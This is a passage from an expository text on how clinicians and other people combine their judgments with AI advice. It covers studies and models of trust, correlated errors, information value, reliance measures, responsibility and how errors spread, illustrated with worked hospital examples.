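One reason could be that people form a single opinion of the AI across tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI was more accurate on some tasks than others. On each trial, participants either accepted its output or acted on their own, and the researchers tracked how accurate participants believed it was.

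Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a doctor thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, and believes this as firmly as if she had seen it get eight out of ten questions right. She then sees it get five of the next ten right. Her estimate should fall to 13 out of 20, or 65%. If she changed it by only half as much as she should, it would fall to about 73%, and she would keep delegating work she should have taken back.

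Beliefs about the AI also carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. If one doctor believes that the AI summarises records with 95% accuracy and another believes 65%, and neither has seen it calculate a drug dose, we would expect the first to be nine to twelve points more confident in its doses.

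Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because an AI that summarises well may be more likely to calculate well, and participants could not have known that the researchers had set the AI's accuracy on each task separately. Some carry-over is therefore reasonable, and whether three to four points is too much depends on how closely the AI's abilities are related. Language models can have very uneven strengths, so for them the safe amount may be small.

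These beliefs strongly predicted whether people delegated. The effect of confidence in one's own ability is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, it reduced delegation when beliefs about the AI were held constant, but according to the introduction, it did not predict delegation. A doctor can delegate well only if her belief about the AI is accurate for the task at hand. A hospital could help by showing the AI's record on that task beside the button that delegates it, such as how many of its last 200 antibiotic doses pharmacists had to correct.

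## Measuring what the human and the AI each add

An AI's accuracy on a task doesn't show how much a doctor adds to it. Suppose half of the ward's alerts are for patients who have sepsis. The doctor alone judges 77% of the alerts correctly, and the AI alone judges 84% correctly. If they combine their judgments as well as possible, they might get 89% right or only 84%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

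### Sensitivity and shared noise

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, treats a judgment as a reading on a noisy scale. Patients with sepsis usually give the doctor a stronger impression of sepsis than patients without it, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the groups in units of noise:

d′ = (average reading with sepsis − average reading without it) ÷ standard deviation within each group

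A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the groups apart. The doctor in this example has a d′ of 1.5 and the AI has 2.0. A judge who becomes more cautious misses fewer patients and raises more false alarms, but her d′ stays the same, so d′ measures ability separately from caution.

Call the doctor's sensitivity *a* and the AI's *b*, and suppose that their noise has the same variance and a correlation of *r*. At *r* = 0, the doctor's overestimating a patient's risk gives no clue to whether the AI has done so too. At *r* = 1, they always err together. The best possible combination of their readings has

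d′² = (a² + b² − 2rab) ÷ (1 − r²)

The last column of the table shows what happens if the doctor weights each reading by its sensitivity but ignores the correlation.

| Correlation of noise | Best combined d′ | Share right | d′ if the doctor ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 89% | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 85% | 2.06 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 84% | 1.91 |

At a correlation of 0.75 the doctor adds nothing. She is still right 77% of the time, but the AI's reading already contains everything useful in hers. The best weight for her reading is proportional to *a* − *rb*, which is 1.5 − 0.75 × 2, or zero. If she gives it any weight, the team does worse than the AI alone. (Above 0.75 the formula rises again, because the best rule would then subtract her reading to cancel the noise they share. It is hard to imagine a ward working that way.)

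A team can therefore gain more from a weaker second judge with different information than from a stronger one who reads the same record. A nurse with a d′ of 1.0 whose noise is independent of the AI's would raise the combined d′ to 2.24, which is more than the doctor does at a correlation of 0.5.

Error overlap, or how often the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases, is easier to observe than correlated noise. In the 100 cases used earlier to measure reliance, the doctor was wrong in 30 and the AI in 20. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong in six cases, but both were wrong in ten. The difference could come from shared information or from a few cases that would be hard for anyone. Asking the doctor to examine the patient before she reads the AI's summary might reduce the overlap if shared information caused it, but not if hard cases did.

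### A model of overlapping information

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model where the overlap comes from. They treat evidence as a pool of small cues, some of which the person has, some the AI has, and some both have. The person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from their own cues, and the model scores them by their average squared error. It has four main variables:

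- **Human precision** (τ_H) is how much evidence the person has. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the noise.
- **AI precision** (τ_A) is how much evidence the AI has.
- **Prior precision** (τ_0) is how much anyone would know without either.
- **Overlap** (λ) is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten cues about the woman in bed 12 and the doctor already knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6.

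A person who used the AI's estimate perfectly would allow for the cues it shares with their own, and seeing it could never make them do worse. Amin and colleagues assume instead that people show correlation neglect, meaning that they treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence and so count the shared cues twice.

Their example of a rare disease, with one change, shows how misleading this can be. One patient in 1,000 has the disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. A patient flagged once has a 6.5% chance of being ill, which rises to 83% after a second, independent flag. But if the AI has only repeated what the doctor saw, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%.

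In the model, the error is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone. If the person sees the AI's estimate but neglects the overlap, the error is 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* is the sum of the three precisions. The table sets the human and prior precisions (τ_H and τ_0) to 1 and the overlap (λ) to 0.6.

| AI precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, ideal use | Best choice if people neglect overlap |
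|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 | Person alone |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 | Person with AI |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 | AI alone |

Amin and colleagues call these three regimes impairment, complementarity and automation. With these numbers, the AI starts to help at a precision of 0.4, and above 1.21 it does better alone than the person does with its help. The person's error still falls as the AI improves, from 0.480 at a precision of 0.8 to 0.433 at 1.5, but the AI's own error falls faster. Raising the AI's precision increases the person's error only while that precision is below about 0.18, and even then the error is never more than 1% above what it would be without AI.

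Whether the person alone, the assisted person or the AI alone does best depends on the overlap. Below 50%, even a weak AI helps. Above 75%, at these precisions, the assisted person never beats both alternatives, so the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI becomes more precise. With less overlap, the AI has to be much more precise before it should work alone. It overtakes the assisted person at about 1.2 times the person's precision when the overlap is 60%, 2.2 times when it is 30%, and 5.7 times when it is 10%.

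Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This also requires the AI to have informative enough cues, because in their model the available cues limit its precision. A ward AI that can't read scanned letters or see a soaked dressing may never reach the threshold for automation, however well it uses the rest of the record.

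### Trust as well as overlap

In practice, people may also give AI advice too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, applies the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds a variable for trust. A trust of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight, and a trust of 0.5 gives it half.

If a person completely ignores overlap, a weak AI can do harm only when the overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2. This threshold is 50% at full trust and 75% at half trust. Lower trust therefore protects people who would otherwise count the same evidence twice, but it also lets a strong AI overtake the team sooner.

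This version of the model connects directly to d′. The human adds nothing when the AI has all of her cues, which happens at a correlation of *r* = 0.75 for the doctor and AI above. A doctor who fully trusts the AI but doesn't account for the cues they share does worse than the AI alone once *r* exceeds about 0.59, where she already has 44% of the AI's cues.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI. Their accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with the AI. People using GPT-4o got 85.1% of questions right, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o got alone. People using Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got 79.5% right, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% Llama got alone.

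The main problem in this experiment was that people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. Double counting mattered less, since the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. When Kong and colleagues simulated a rule with better-calibrated trust, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 with Llama. The rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on each question, whereas real users could read Llama's answer and notice when it made no sense. More trust can therefore reduce accuracy, even where people trust the AI too little on average.

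The overlap estimates are uncertain because they are based on how the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy vary together across questions, which could also reflect some questions being hard for everybody. Overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. This doesn't prove that people and AI share more evidence in mathematics, because mathematics questions may well vary more in difficulty.

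### Radiologists and an AI with the same X-ray

A radiologist and an AI that look at the same image are much more likely to share evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest version of the radiology study mentioned earlier. In it, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI gave a probability for each finding, based only on the X-ray.

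To analyse how people combine evidence, the researchers needed the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without AI. In one part of the experiment, radiologists saw each patient four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's answer. In another, radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then with it. These two parts involved 68 of the 227 radiologists.

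The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. Statistically combining its prediction with the radiologist's unaided opinion raised this to 0.88, so the radiologists added some information, but not much. The equivalent d′ rose from about 1.47 to 1.66, the same gain as from adding an independent judge with a d′ of about 0.8.

In practice the gain did not appear, although radiologists reduced the average difference between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Access to clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

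The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that a finding was absent, and were usually right, less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how radiologists might have combined the evidence. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists made both mistakes mentioned earlier. They treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and gave it too little weight (0.26 of the correct weight, compared with 0.88 for their own evidence).

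Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI also gives 30%. Taken alone, a score of 30% raises the odds of the finding to nearly four times what they were before anyone looked. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, and we ignore the small discount on her own view, she would raise her estimate to 38%.

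| What the AI's 30% is based on | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow she saw | 30% | 38% | She raises it when she should not |
| Entirely separate evidence | 62% | 38% | She raises it too little |

Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would fix the mistake in the second row but worsen the one in the first. Radiologists who do worse with the AI must also be misjudging the overlap, because if they only underweighted the AI, they would still move in the right direction and improve.

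This supports the assumption of correlation neglect in the model by Amin and colleagues. But the experiment also shows that a single regime for a whole task is too coarse, because the same AI helped with some X-rays and did harm with others, depending on how confident its prediction was. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

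This experiment alone doesn't justify a hospital adopting that division. The AI dates from 2019 and showed only probabilities. A system that explained what it had detected might help radiologists recognise the overlap. The experiment also measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these findings have no definitive test. If the specialists and the AI misread a shadow in the same way, both count as right. But the main results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways, such as by keeping only the cases where the specialists' opinion was clear.

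The radiology result seems to conflict with ChatBench, where Kong and colleagues rejected complete correlation neglect. But they could estimate people's awareness of overlap only very roughly, because there was so little of it. Both studies found that people gave AI evidence between a quarter and a third of its proper weight, even though the participants and tasks were very different.

### The value of information

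None of these measures takes account of how much a mistake matters. The value of information does. It is the gain in expected payoff from a signal, if someone uses it as well as possible, given what they already know:

Value of a signal = best expected payoff with the signal − best expected payoff without it

Suppose that of 100 patients like the woman in bed 12, 90 have sepsis and 10 are bleeding. As before, haemoglobin falls sharply in 10% of those with sepsis and 80% of those who are bleeding.

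| Haemoglobin | Sepsis | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 9 | 8 |
| Steady | 81 | 2 |

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the result has no value. Sepsis is slightly more likely even when haemoglobin has fallen, so the doctor treats everyone for sepsis and is wrong ten times, with or without the result.

Now suppose that treating a septic patient for bleeding does one unit of harm, and treating a bleeding patient for sepsis does five. Without the result, the doctor still treats everyone for sepsis, and her ten mistakes do 50 units of harm. With it, she treats for bleeding the 17 patients whose haemoglobin has fallen. She is wrong about nine of them, which does nine units of harm, and she treats two bleeding patients for sepsis, which does ten. The total falls to 19 units, so the result prevents 31 units of harm.

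If the doctor has already seen the haemoglobin, an AI that points it out adds nothing, however accurate it is. A hospital therefore can't judge from the AI's accuracy alone how useful it will be to a particular doctor. Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. In the rare-disease example, neither flag alone would justify a treatment that requires 50% confidence, so each is worthless by itself, but together they can justify it.

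Researchers can also ask what information a person's decisions contain. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines the value of an additional signal as the payoff an ideal user would gain by adding it to the information already in those decisions. For example, if adding a haemoglobin result to the information in a doctor's decisions would still increase the payoff, the doctor has probably not made full use of that result.

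*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged videos of people. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible value, and participants' unaided decisions contained about 15%. After participants saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone. The AI's predictions reflected whether a face flickered, while participants' decisions depended more on whether someone in the video had dark skin. Participants and the AI were therefore using different information, but participants did not combine it well.

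Under this measure, a doctor who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would score as high as one who was always right, because an ideal user could reverse her answers. The score measures what someone could learn from her decisions, so it can be high even when her patients get the wrong treatment.

### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

A doctor who does worse than she could with AI may be following it too often or too rarely. Or she may follow it at the right rate but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. They look at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's and compare three scores:

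- the best score anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers, using the information available in each case
- the best score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does but chooses the cases perfectly
- the person's actual score

The gap between the first and second scores is the reliance loss, and the gap between the second and third is the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain over always following the person or the AI, whichever is better, but counting cases is easier here.

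In the 100 cases used earlier, the doctor and the AI disagreed 30 times. The AI was right in 20 of these disagreements, and the doctor followed it in 20. She followed it the right number of times, but in six of those cases it was wrong. She got 78 cases right, instead of the 90 she would have got by following the AI only when it was right. The relative reliance measures described above would show only that she sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong and sometimes rejected it when it was right.

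She could have reached 90, however, only if she had known who was right each time. Suppose instead that she could know only whether the AI had the complete record. The AI had it in 18 of the disagreements and was right in 16 of those. In the other 12, it was right in only 4.

| What the doctor could know in each disagreement | Best possible score | Best score at her rate of reliance | Her score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
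|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right | 90 | 90 | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| Whether the AI's record is complete | 84 | 83.3 | 78 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Nothing about the case | 80 | 76.7 | 78 | 3.3 | −1.3 |

The diagnosis depends on what we assume she could have known about individual cases. If she knew nothing about them, she should always have followed the AI, so following it 67% of the time counts as underreliance. But the negative number in the last row means she did slightly better than someone who followed the AI at random at the same rate, so she must have known something. Researchers have to establish what she could have known before they can blame her for poor discrimination.

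Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people with AI advice answered questions from the US law school admission test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from poor choices about which questions to accept its advice on. General warnings to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little.

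In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on it. This made the experiment a poor test of whether explanations can produce complementarity. In a third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may help people follow the AI at a more sensible rate without helping them see when it is wrong.

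In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues estimated the best possible score by assuming that each case's details revealed the right answer, as in the first row of the table. This assumption can exaggerate the discrimination loss, but they report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, led to the same conclusions.

### How much of the action depends on the human

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to measure how much a person contributes to what finally happens. They combined the four-stage model with information theory, so that the human and the machine can each pass information on at every stage. Their main examples are weapon systems, where governments often promise to keep a human in control. In its simplest form, their measure is

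Responsibility = H(action | AI output) ÷ H(action)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the doctor's action once we know the AI's output, and the bottom is the uncertainty before we know it. Her responsibility is 0% if she always does what the AI recommends, since no uncertainty remains, and 100% if her actions have no relation to the AI's output.

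Suppose the ward treats half of its patients, so H(action) is one bit, and the doctor departs from the AI at the same rate whether or not it recommends treatment. If that rate is *p*, her responsibility is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is about 47% if she departs from the AI in 10% of cases and about 14% if she does so in 2%.

The measure is the same whether or not she was right to depart from the AI. The next table compares three doctors who each depart from the AI in 100 of 1,000 cases. The AI alone is right in 900 of the 1,000.

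| Which 100 recommendations the doctor rejects | Final decisions that are right | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 wrong ones | 1,000 | 47% |
| 100 at random | About 820 | 47% |
| 100 right ones | 800 | 47% |

A doctor who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 100%. A hospital that rewarded high scores would encourage arbitrary disagreement.

A low score is also ambiguous, like the agreement and approval rates discussed earlier. A doctor who stops only one order in 1,000 scores about 1%, even though that order might have killed a patient.

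Douer and Meyer study what they call causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to the outcome, as distinct from moral and legal responsibility. But entropy calculated from ordinary records measures only how strongly actions are associated with AI output. To show that the AI caused the actions, a hospital would have to vary the output, for example by randomly withholding it from some doctors in a simulation.

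The measure is still useful as a check on official claims. Douer and Meyer found that a person's share is often low even when they have major functions in the system, so they argue that policies of keeping a human in the loop can mislead. If doctors depart from an AI's advice in 2% of cases, the hospital should at least find out why before it says that the doctors decide. Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and its probabilities are known, and it leaves out time. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the model, describes itself as an initial step.

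### The data each measure needs

| Measure | Data needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Best combined d′ | Graded judgments by the human and the AI, made separately on the same cases, and the correct answers | Whether anyone combines the judgments well, or why their errors coincide |
| Overlap and trust | The same, plus the human's judgments with AI, ideally with two AIs that differ in overlap | Which facts the human and the AI share |
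| Value of information | Signals, decisions and outcomes for many cases, and a cost for each kind of mistake | Harm that nobody gave a cost, or the value of a signal that nobody recorded |
| Reliance and discrimination loss | The human's first answer, the AI's advice, the final answer, the correct answer and the payoffs | Why the person misjudged a case, or the quality of answers that match neither recommendation |
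| Responsibility | AI outputs and final actions over a long, stable period | Whether the actions were right, or whether the AI influenced them |

A hospital could calculate responsibility from its existing records, but this measure is the least connected to whether patients do well. The other measures require knowing the correct answers, which a ward often doesn't have. For example, doctors rarely check for sepsis in patients nobody suspected of having it.

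The missing allergy letter is a problem for every measure in the table. If neither the doctor nor the AI has seen it, they will make the same errors, but nobody will be able to tell why from their judgments. The letter's value can be calculated only after somebody has found it and added it to the data.

The doctor's unaided judgment is also hard to obtain once AI is part of ordinary work. If she reads the AI's summary before giving her "first" answer, that answer already depends on which facts the AI selected. Her errors will then overlap more with the AI's, and she will appear to add little, even if she would have noticed the falling haemoglobin in the original record. To measure what she can add, the hospital would have to let her read that record before she sees any AI output, at least for a random sample of patients.

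## How errors spread across stages, people and time

Knowing which of the four stages an error started in doesn't show where it will spread. On the ward, the missing allergy letter led to a recommendation for penicillin and then to a signed order. A doctor on the next shift may assume from the signed order that somebody has already checked for allergies.

Two models describe the spread of errors better than a sequence of stages does. One treats people and AI as coupled control loops, and the other treats knowledge as the joint product of people, tools and records.

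### People and AI as control loops

A technician running an industrial oven reads the thermometer, compares the reading with the target temperature, and adjusts the heat. A thermostat does the same. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) uses this similarity to describe people and AI systems in the same terms. Each has an input function that builds a picture of the current situation, a reference function that supplies the goals and methods for judging it, and an output function that acts on the difference between the situation and the goals. The action changes the situation, and the process repeats.

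When a person and an AI system share a task, both contribute to each function. In emergency care, for example, a program might use health data to predict what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that he doesn't speak the language and will need extra help. The loops can contain smaller loops. A writing assistant might search the web before it answers, and it needs a way to determine when it has searched enough. If it stops too early, the larger loop starts with incomplete information.

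Schrills and Franke define three "integration qualities" that describe how well the person and the AI work together.

| Quality | When it exists | How it could fail at bed 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Input adequacy | The person and the AI together have enough sufficiently correct information for the task | Neither has the allergy letter |
| Reference consonance | The goals and methods of one do not contradict those of the other | The AI looks for the best treatment for sepsis while the doctor is still trying to find out what is wrong |
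| Output operativity | Both are able to act in a way that helps with the task | The alert gives a high risk score but no test that would tell sepsis from bleeding |

Consonance doesn't require identical goals or methods. For example, a driver may think about when she wants to arrive while her route planner calculates the length of the trip, and the two don't conflict.

People often notice a shortfall in one of these qualities and try to correct it. Users of COVID-19 exposure apps considered whether they had worn a mask or been indoors, because the apps' risk scores often left this out. Such corrections can stop an error from spreading, but only if somebody notices the problem. Schrills and Franke distinguish between the information a task requires and what the person or the AI judges to be missing. The two differ in the allergy letter example, where the information is inadequate but looks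 adequate to the doctor, so she has no reason to look for more.

Schrills and Franke present the model as a conceptual framework and design aid, "not as a fully validated predictive theory". They don't yet know whether the three qualities are independent of one another, how to measure them reliably, or whether they predict behaviour better than existing concepts such as trust. They support the model by sorting published findings into the three categories. This shows that the categories can describe many kinds of behaviour, but none of these findings could have shown the model to be wrong. One of their predictions is that letting users see and correct what a system knows will raise input adequacy, which is nearly true by definition. A better test would be whether such a display also leads to fewer wrong decisions.

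The loop model's main advantage over the four-stage model of 2000 is that it describes repeated exchanges, such as those between a person and a language model. Schrills and Franke argue that the older model helps designers decide what a machine should do but largely leaves the human with whatever tasks remain. However, the loop model gives no error rates, so a hospital can't use it alone to calculate how many mistakes will reach patients.

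### Shared situation awareness

Input adequacy measures the combined knowledge of the person and the AI, so by this measure the team knows about the allergy even if the woman's daughter has told only the nurse, not the doctor who prescribes. Schrills and Franke acknowledge that extending their model to several people and AI agents raises questions of hierarchy and role that could make the model less clear.

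Shared situation awareness fills part of this gap, because it concerns what team members understand in common. They don't all need to know everything. The pharmacist can do his job without knowing about the soaked dressing, but he, the nurse and the doctor all need to know about the allergy.

| What the team believes | Do they agree? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| All three know about the allergy | Yes | Nothing more |
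| Only the nurse knows | No, though they may not realise it | Talking to one another, or a note that all of them see |
| All three think there is no allergy, because the summary lists none | Yes | Something outside the summary, such as the patient, her daughter or the letter |

The situations in the first and third rows look the same to team members. A researcher who measured only agreement would give both teams the same score, so a measure of shared awareness also has to compare the members' beliefs with the facts. An AI summary that everyone reads can move a team from the second row to the first if the summary is right, or to the third if it is wrong.

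The same problem affects questionnaires about the AI. Schrills and Franke cite one in which people report whether the agent had access to all relevant information and whether it shared relevant information with them. A doctor can partly answer the second question from experience, but she can't answer the first unless she already knows which documents exist.

### Knowledge produced by people, tools and records

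Distributed cognition is the idea that thinking can take place across a group of people and their tools as well as in individual minds. Edwin Hutchins developed it from a study of ship navigation, where sailors find their position using charts, instruments and one another's work, and no one sailor has the whole calculation in their head. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, applies the idea to military command. The intelligence officer, the operations officer, the lawyer and the commander each contribute to the choice of a target, and shared lists and rules connect their work. AI takes over much of the data sorting and can also suggest explanations, for example when it flags a group of armoured vehicles as too spread out for a defensive position.

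Philosophers disagree about whether such a system knows anything. Hutchins and the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina come close to saying that it does, while Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt hold that the system can produce knowledge but only people can have it. Either way, nobody in a hospital sees the whole process, so a person who does her own part well can still pass on someone else's error. Pfaff adds that AI changes how quickly weak assumptions can spread through a badly designed system.

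AI can also reduce the number of people who might notice an error, because it lets smaller teams do the same work. Pfaff cites a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that a US Army corps used AI to do with 20 people what had required significantly more during the Iraq War.

Pfaff argues that past accuracy isn't enough to establish trust in such a system. An operator can check whether a program correctly identified a tank, but a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. Similarly, some patients die despite getting the right treatment. He therefore proposes judging how well the whole system of people and machines fits its environment, using three kinds of fit.

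| Kind of fit | What Pfaff would measure | A question for the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system shows the situation accurately, in suitable detail, with anomalies and uncertainty visible, and without using too many resources | Does the screen show that the AI hasn't read the scanned letters? |
| Inferential | Whether its explanations are plausible, consistent with other knowledge, suited to the current situation and useful for action | Does sepsis explain the fall in haemoglobin? |
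| Output and adaptability | Whether it leads to good decisions, learns from results and reconsiders alternatives | Does the diagnosis change if fluids and antibiotics don't help? |

Pfaff proposes these measures but reports no experiment that tests them. Some depend heavily on judgment. To measure plausibility, for example, people would score how well each explanation accounts for the evidence. On the ward, sepsis would score highly because it explains everything in the summary, and no one could tell from the score that the haemoglobin result was missing. Good inferential fit is therefore worth little unless the scorers have information from outside the system. Pfaff also defines a good enough fit as one better than any competitor's, which makes sense for an army but gives a hospital no obvious standard.

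His account of how members of a system depend on one another is more immediately useful, because errors spread differently under each kind of dependence. In sequential work, one person's output becomes the next person's input, so an error passes from one to the next. In pooled work, people contribute separately and someone combines the results, so the others can outvote one person's error unless they made it too. In reciprocal work, each side keeps responding to the other, so an error can come back to the person who made it.

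### An error chain in 10,000 cases

Errors are easiest to calculate when the work is sequential. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases. Its filter drops a vital fact in 5% of them, its summary distorts a vital fact in 4% of the rest, and its recommendation is wrong in 10% of the cases that remain. A doctor reviews every recommendation and catches 70% of the errors made at the last step, but none of the earlier ones, because she sees only the filtered and summarized information.

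| Step | Cases without an error so far | New errors | Caught by the doctor | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Summary | 9,500 | 380 | 0 | 380 |
| Recommendation | 9,120 | 912 | 638 | 274 |
| Total | | 1,792 | 638 | 1,154 |

As a formula:

Undetected error = 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.04) + (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.10 × 0.30) ≈ 0.115

About 11.5% of cases end with an undetected error, and about three quarters of these errors (880 of 1,154) arose before the recommendation. The doctor catches 36% of all the errors in the chain, but if the hospital tested her only on faulty recommendations, it would find that she catches 70%.

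The next table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | Undetected error |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5% |
| The doctor catches 90% of recommendation errors | 9.7% |
| The filter drops a vital fact half as often | 9.2% |
| The doctor still catches 70% of recommendation errors, and also 30% of the earlier ones | 8.9% |
| The doctor catches every recommendation error | 8.8% |

A doctor who caught every faulty recommendation but none of the earlier errors would do only slightly better than one who missed 30% of faulty recommendations and caught 30% of the earlier errors. To catch earlier errors, a doctor has to check some of the original evidence. Asking the patient about allergies might be enough in some cases, and it takes less time than reading the whole record.

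All these numbers are invented, and the calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every missing or distorted fact leads to a wrong decision. If only half of them did, and the other cases continued down the chain as usual, undetected error would be about 7.3%, and about three fifths of it would still come from the filter and the summary.
- The doctor never notices an earlier error. In practice, a strange recommendation might lead her back to the record, or the nurse might mention the soaked dressing.
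- The doctor never rejects a correct recommendation. If she did so in 5% of the 8,208 cases where everything was right, she would add about 410 mistakes.
- The rates apply to cases that have had no error so far. A hospital that measured each program separately on all its patients would probably overestimate the total, because long and complicated records are likely to cause trouble at every step, and the same patients would be counted more than once.

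The example also treats each case as finished once the doctor has reviewed it, but on a ward her decision goes into the record, and the AI may read it the next day. Suppose the AI writes each day's progress note from the previous day's note, and each new note has a 4% chance of distorting a particular fact. If nobody corrects the notes, the chance that the fact is wrong by the seventh note is 1 − 0.96⁷, or about 25%. If the AI goes back to the original documents every day, the chance stays at 4%. If the AI uses the previous note but staff correct half of the wrong notes each day, the chance levels off at about 8%.

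Repetition can also make a wrong fact look better supported. A doctor who finds "no known allergies" in seven notes may feel surer than if she had found it in one, although the last six notes only copied the first. (Finding such paths before they do harm is the purpose of hazard analysis.)

### One AI advising several people

Hospitals often protect patients by asking for a second opinion. This kind of pooled work helps most when the two doctors make different mistakes. If both use the same AI, they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

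Suppose three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. Without AI, each doctor is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Then all three get advice from the same AI, which is right 90% of the time. Each doctor is now right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong.

| | Without AI | With the same AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each doctor is right | 80% | 88.5% |
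| The majority is right | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Gain from voting | 9.6 points | 3.0 points |
| All three agree on the wrong answer | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The AI makes every doctor better and the group slightly better, but a second or third opinion now adds much less. If the doctors' errors had stayed independent, a majority would have been right 96.3% of the time. Unanimous mistakes are also about four times as common, and these are the hardest to catch because nobody on the team objects. When the AI is wrong, the majority is right in only about 22% of cases, so a single doctor would do better than the vote. (The formula for correlated judges given earlier describes a similar loss for a doctor and an AI.)

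*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence of this effect. Participants in virtual reality watched the ground from a simulated drone and classified objects as targets or non-targets. An AI marked each object with its own classification, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers simulated teams of two to eight people by combining participants' answers afterwards. These results are for the dimly lit version of the task.

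| | Teams of two, majority vote | Teams of eight, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 84.5% | 89.4% |
| AI right | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.5% | 42.6% |

The average individual was right in about 84.5% of all trials. If eight people of that ability made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98.6% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The simulated teams reached only 89.4%, so their members must often have been wrong on the same trials. Most of this overlap came from trials in which the AI was wrong. The average individual was right in 43.5% of those trials, so a majority vote could not help much.

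Giving more weight to confident people raised the score of eight-person teams on these trials only slightly, to 54.4%. Even people who said they were very highly confident were right only about 58% of the time. Baker and colleagues scored 68.3% with a method that ignored what people said and used brain signals recorded before they answered. They suggest that the brain still registered what people had seen after the AI had influenced their answers. However, this was an analysis of recorded data, and nobody has shown that the method would work on a hospital ward.

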